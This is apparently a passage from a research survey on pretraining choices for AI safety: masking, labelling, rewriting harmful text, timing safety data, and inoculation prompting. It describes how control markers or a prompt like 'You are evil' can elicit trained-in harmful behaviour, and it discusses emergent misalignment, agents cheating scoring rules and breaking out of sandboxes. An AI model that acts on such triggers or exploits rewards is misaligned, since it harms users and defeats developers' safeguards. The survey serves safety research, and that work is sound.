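How much a model learns from masked text probably depends on which words are masked. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and masked only the authors' names. The masked model gave fully correct answers to 20.8% of questions about them, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training and 3.5% with no training. It wrote an author's name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. The facts were in unmasked words, so the model still learned most of them. Rathi and Radford masked the medical facts, so their models were not trained to produce them.

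Models still learn something from masked text. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models further on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. Among the largest models, those trained with loss masking took about twice as long to catch up as those trained with document filtering, but only about a quarter as long as those trained with the medical tokens replaced by blanks. Reading the masked words as context had evidently given the loss-masked models a head start. This is a drawback for a developer who wants to remove the knowledge, but it is useful for one who wants the model to recognise danger.

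A developer could apply the same method to trajectories. Suppose a driver turns too sharply, skids, and then steers out of the skid. If the developer masks only the sharp turn, the skid stays in the policy's input and the policy still trains on the recovery. A hazard classifier might instead flag everything from the turn until the car is straight again. Masking all of that would probably produce the equivalent of the medical models, a policy that can detect a skid but has not been trained to recover from it.

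### Labelling harmful text

Labelling still trains the model on harmful text, so it learns to write both harmful and harmless text, and the developer then asks for the harmless kind. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes an early form called conditional training. An automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of the training text, and the developer puts a "good" marker before those that reach a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. When people use the model, the developer has it continue from a "good" marker and blocks it from writing either marker itself.

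Labelling wastes less text than filtering when the scorer makes mistakes. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later thesis on the same method, also explains that a stricter threshold makes a filter remove more text, while labelling only changes which marker the text gets. A harmless sentence with the wrong marker still teaches the model grammar and facts. However, conditional training reduced the models' general capabilities somewhat. The researchers conjectured that the models had seen too little text without markers and that including some would help.

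In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) split their text into pieces of 2,000 tokens and scored each piece for toxicity with the Perspective API. They labelled most pieces that scored 0.5 or more and some or most of those below 0.1, which left most of the text unlabelled. One method, MEDA, adds a toxicity score to the beginning of a piece, such as "toxicity: 0.1". The other, INST, adds a sentence that describes the text as toxic or non-toxic, or an instruction to continue it in that manner. With INST, about 65% of the pieces had no label.

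The researchers put the non-toxic label in front of every prompt to get harmless output. They also tested whether the models could detect offensive and insulting text, using 32 worked examples in the prompt and no label. They compared these methods with one filter that replaced toxic pieces with harmless ones and another that dropped whole documents without replacing them. All changes in the table are relative to ordinary training.

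| Method | Change in chance of toxic output | Change in detection score |
|---|---|---|
| MEDA | −54% | +1.4% |
| INST | −61% | +1.3% |
| Filter with harmless replacements | −17% | +2.5% |
| Filter without replacements | −5% | −8% |

The first three rows are averages over four models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the last row comes from a single model with 357 million.

Labelling clearly reduced toxic output more than filtering did, but this experiment doesn't show that it preserves recognition better. The filter that used replacements did slightly better on recognition than either label. At 8.3 billion parameters INST moved just ahead, gaining 12.7% against 11.5%. The result with replacements doesn't necessarily contradict Longpre and colleagues' finding that toxicity filtering weakens recognition, because this filter replaced only about 4% of the text and their mildest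 filters also did little harm. The 8% loss without replacements is harder to explain, because that filter removed only 2.5% of the documents. It came from one small model, so chance may have played a part.

Exact labels were less useful than rough ones. With the smallest model, labeling text with the classifier's exact score, such as 0.67, reduced the chance of toxic output by only 7%, compared with 36% when all toxic text had the same label.

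The main weakness of labelling is that the labels can also be used to elicit the harmful behaviour. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who puts the toxic label in front of a prompt can get toxic text. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to control markers in general, because the model has learned the harmful behaviour and an attacker with its parameters can manipulate the markers. The robot-training method RECAP, which labels each action as better or worse than expected, carries the same risk if someone changes the label, though the consequences are less serious for a task like folding shirts than for a break-in.

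In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in unsafe training text, amounting to 5% of its length. The model learned to predict the marker when its own text was becoming unsafe. Their method for generating answers, Safe Beam Search, uses these predictions to avoid unsafe text. It keeps several partial answers and checks how probable the marker is as the next token of each. It then drops the half where the marker is most probable and continues with the most likely of the rest.

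This turns recognition into a safeguard only while the developer controls how the model generates text, because someone who downloads the model can switch the search off. Maini and colleagues also tested a model that was given the marker only during instruction training. After further training on harmless maths problems, it complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for the model that had the marker in pretraining. The model with the marker in pretraining seems to have had the team's other safety data as well, so the timing of the marker may not explain the whole gap.

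### Rewriting harmful text

Rewriting a harmful text removes the harm but keeps the subject. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method designed to stay close to the original meaning.

1. A language model receives the toxic text with an instruction to rewrite it without the toxicity.
2. A smaller model, trained on toxic text, predicts the next token alongside the rewriting model. Where the two disagree, the method lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most.
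3. The rewriting model produces several versions, and the method keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

The strength of the second step depends on how far the two models disagree. If δ is the distance between their predictions, the strength is

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).

When the models agree, δ and α are both 0 and the token scores stay the same, so the method interferes little with harmless text. When δ is 1.72, α is 0.5. A larger α lowers the scores of more tokens and lowers each by more.

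In the third step, with equal weights, a version's score is half its non-toxicity (1 minus its toxicity) plus half its similarity. A version with toxicity 0.1 and similarity 0.8 scores 0.85, higher than a less toxic but less faithful version with toxicity 0.02 and similarity 0.6, which scores 0.79.

Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned four existing models on the result. For GPT2-XL, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.54 to 0.18, compared with 0.42 for the best competing method. On insults about disability, a category the rewritten text did not include, it fell from 0.40 to 0.19. Most of the reduction came from fine-tuning, since rewriting by instruction alone lowered the chance only to 0.48.

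The models' writing also got worse. For GPT2-XL, perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and a measure of variety in word pairs halved. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and tone. Readers need these cues to recognise abuse, and the study did not test recognition of abuse. A model pretrained on such rewrites might know no more about insults than one whose developer had deleted the insults.

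Maini and colleagues rewrote unsafe web pages to explain the harm. In one example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains lynching and racism. The rewrite keeps the page's moral meaning, but the excerpt in their paper doesn't mention Duluth or the year.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that a classifier had scored for safety from 0 (safe) to 5. They added rewritten pages, dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and educational articles about why the harm is wrong. Every model then received the same safety training, after which almost none complied with harmful requests. Differences between the models appeared after the researchers trained them further on ordinary maths problems, which often weakens safety training.

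| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| All of the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| Also with refusals | 25.1% |
| Also with moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with markers and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worse than the model trained on everything. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that never sees unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but the gap is only 5 points, and the filter also removed a lot of ordinary information about sensitive subjects. In addition, the test measures only whether a model complies, not whether it knows enough to do damage.

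The gains from the added text are larger and rise at every step, but that text was also written to teach good conduct, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing about harm from the benefit of practising refusals. A version with refusals but no rewritten text would help separate them. The paper's introduction mentions modest over-refusal, but its test on 300 harmless questions that look harmful found no loss of helpfulness.

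Rewriting is riskier for trajectories than for text. If a developer changes a crash into a safe stop but keeps the driver's actions the same, the agent learns a false consequence of those actions, just as it would from an optimistic world model. Ding's relabelling of failed web sessions avoids this because it changes only the request, not the actions or results. A developer could also add commentary to an episode, such as why a command destroyed the records, without changing the actions or results.

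### When to introduce the material

In *Safety Pretraining*, the added safety data was present from the start of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is the best time. They used the same model size and the same kinds of safety data, and pretrained each model on 600 billion tokens. One model trained from the start (0%) on the mixture with rewritten pages, refusals and markers. Two others trained only on safe text at first, then switched to the mixture after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth trained only on safe text (100%).

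They tested each model with ordinary sampling and with Safe Beam Search. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Against GCG, the automated attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

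With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. This matches the earlier result but does not independently confirm it, because the research teams overlap and the models and data are similar.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general knowledge before it is trained on the safety data. Safe Beam Search probably needs the early start because it relies on a reliable link between the marker and unsafe text, which longer exposure strengthens. This doesn't explain why a later start was more robust to GCG.

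In the same study, the earlier the safety data entered training, the more cleanly a probe on the model's activations could separate safe from unsafe web pages, especially with the markers. With ordinary sampling, though, a later start usually gave a safer model. Better recognition therefore didn't guarantee safer behaviour unless something used it, as Safe Beam Search does.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that a model that starts later also sees less safety data, so the comparison can't fully separate timing from amount. They argue that timing matters because more data did not consistently give a safer model. That is reasonable, but a short exposure might be enough, with little benefit from the rest. Training each model on the same amount of safety data, starting at different points, would settle the question. General ability varied little, with average scores between 35.6% and 37.2% on seven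 standard tests.

The best time to intervene depends on the goal. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed medical knowledge much less effectively when it began 40% of the way through training than when it began at the start. Wang and colleagues, however, improved recognition of toxicity in only the last 1,020 steps of pretraining. Since recognition may be teachable late, an agent could plausibly be trained on ordinary successful work first and on hazards afterwards, though no study here tested that order on trajectories.

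### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers sometimes cannot avoid training on bad behaviour, for example when a useful collection of code is full of security flaws. Training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave far outside programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests a simple remedy, which is to openly request the bad behaviour during training. The researchers trained a model on insecure code preceded by a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the input, that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. They removed the prompt before testing the model.

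Without the prompt, the model very rarely showed the broader misbehaviour. One likely reason is that the prompt already makes the bad behaviour probable, so training has less to change. If a model would write a flawed line of code with probability 0.01 by default and 0.5 after an instruction to be malicious, the loss on that line is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.7 with it. The smaller loss puts less pressure on the model to change its general character, and what it does learn becomes tied to the instruction.

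The model still learned the behaviour. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and prompts telling the model that it wrote insecure code or secure code each brought back some of it. Inoculation therefore has the same weakness as labelling, but the trigger is harder to control because people may set it off with wording the developer never used in training.

This implies that the effect of a bad example depends on what the model reads alongside it, which filtering based on the example alone doesn't account for. The same flawed code could teach a model to be careless, or teach it what careless code looks like when someone asks for it. Agent developers could try this in reinforcement learning environments they know can be cheated, by stating in the task that exploiting the scoring rule is allowed. The agent would still get better at cheating, so the method would suit small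 faults better than dangerous skills such as breaking out of a sandbox.

An agent also reads far more text that could act as a trigger than a chatbot does, including web pages, files and messages from other agents. The "secure code" result is a particular problem for coding agents, because a company that deploys one has good reason to give it that instruction.
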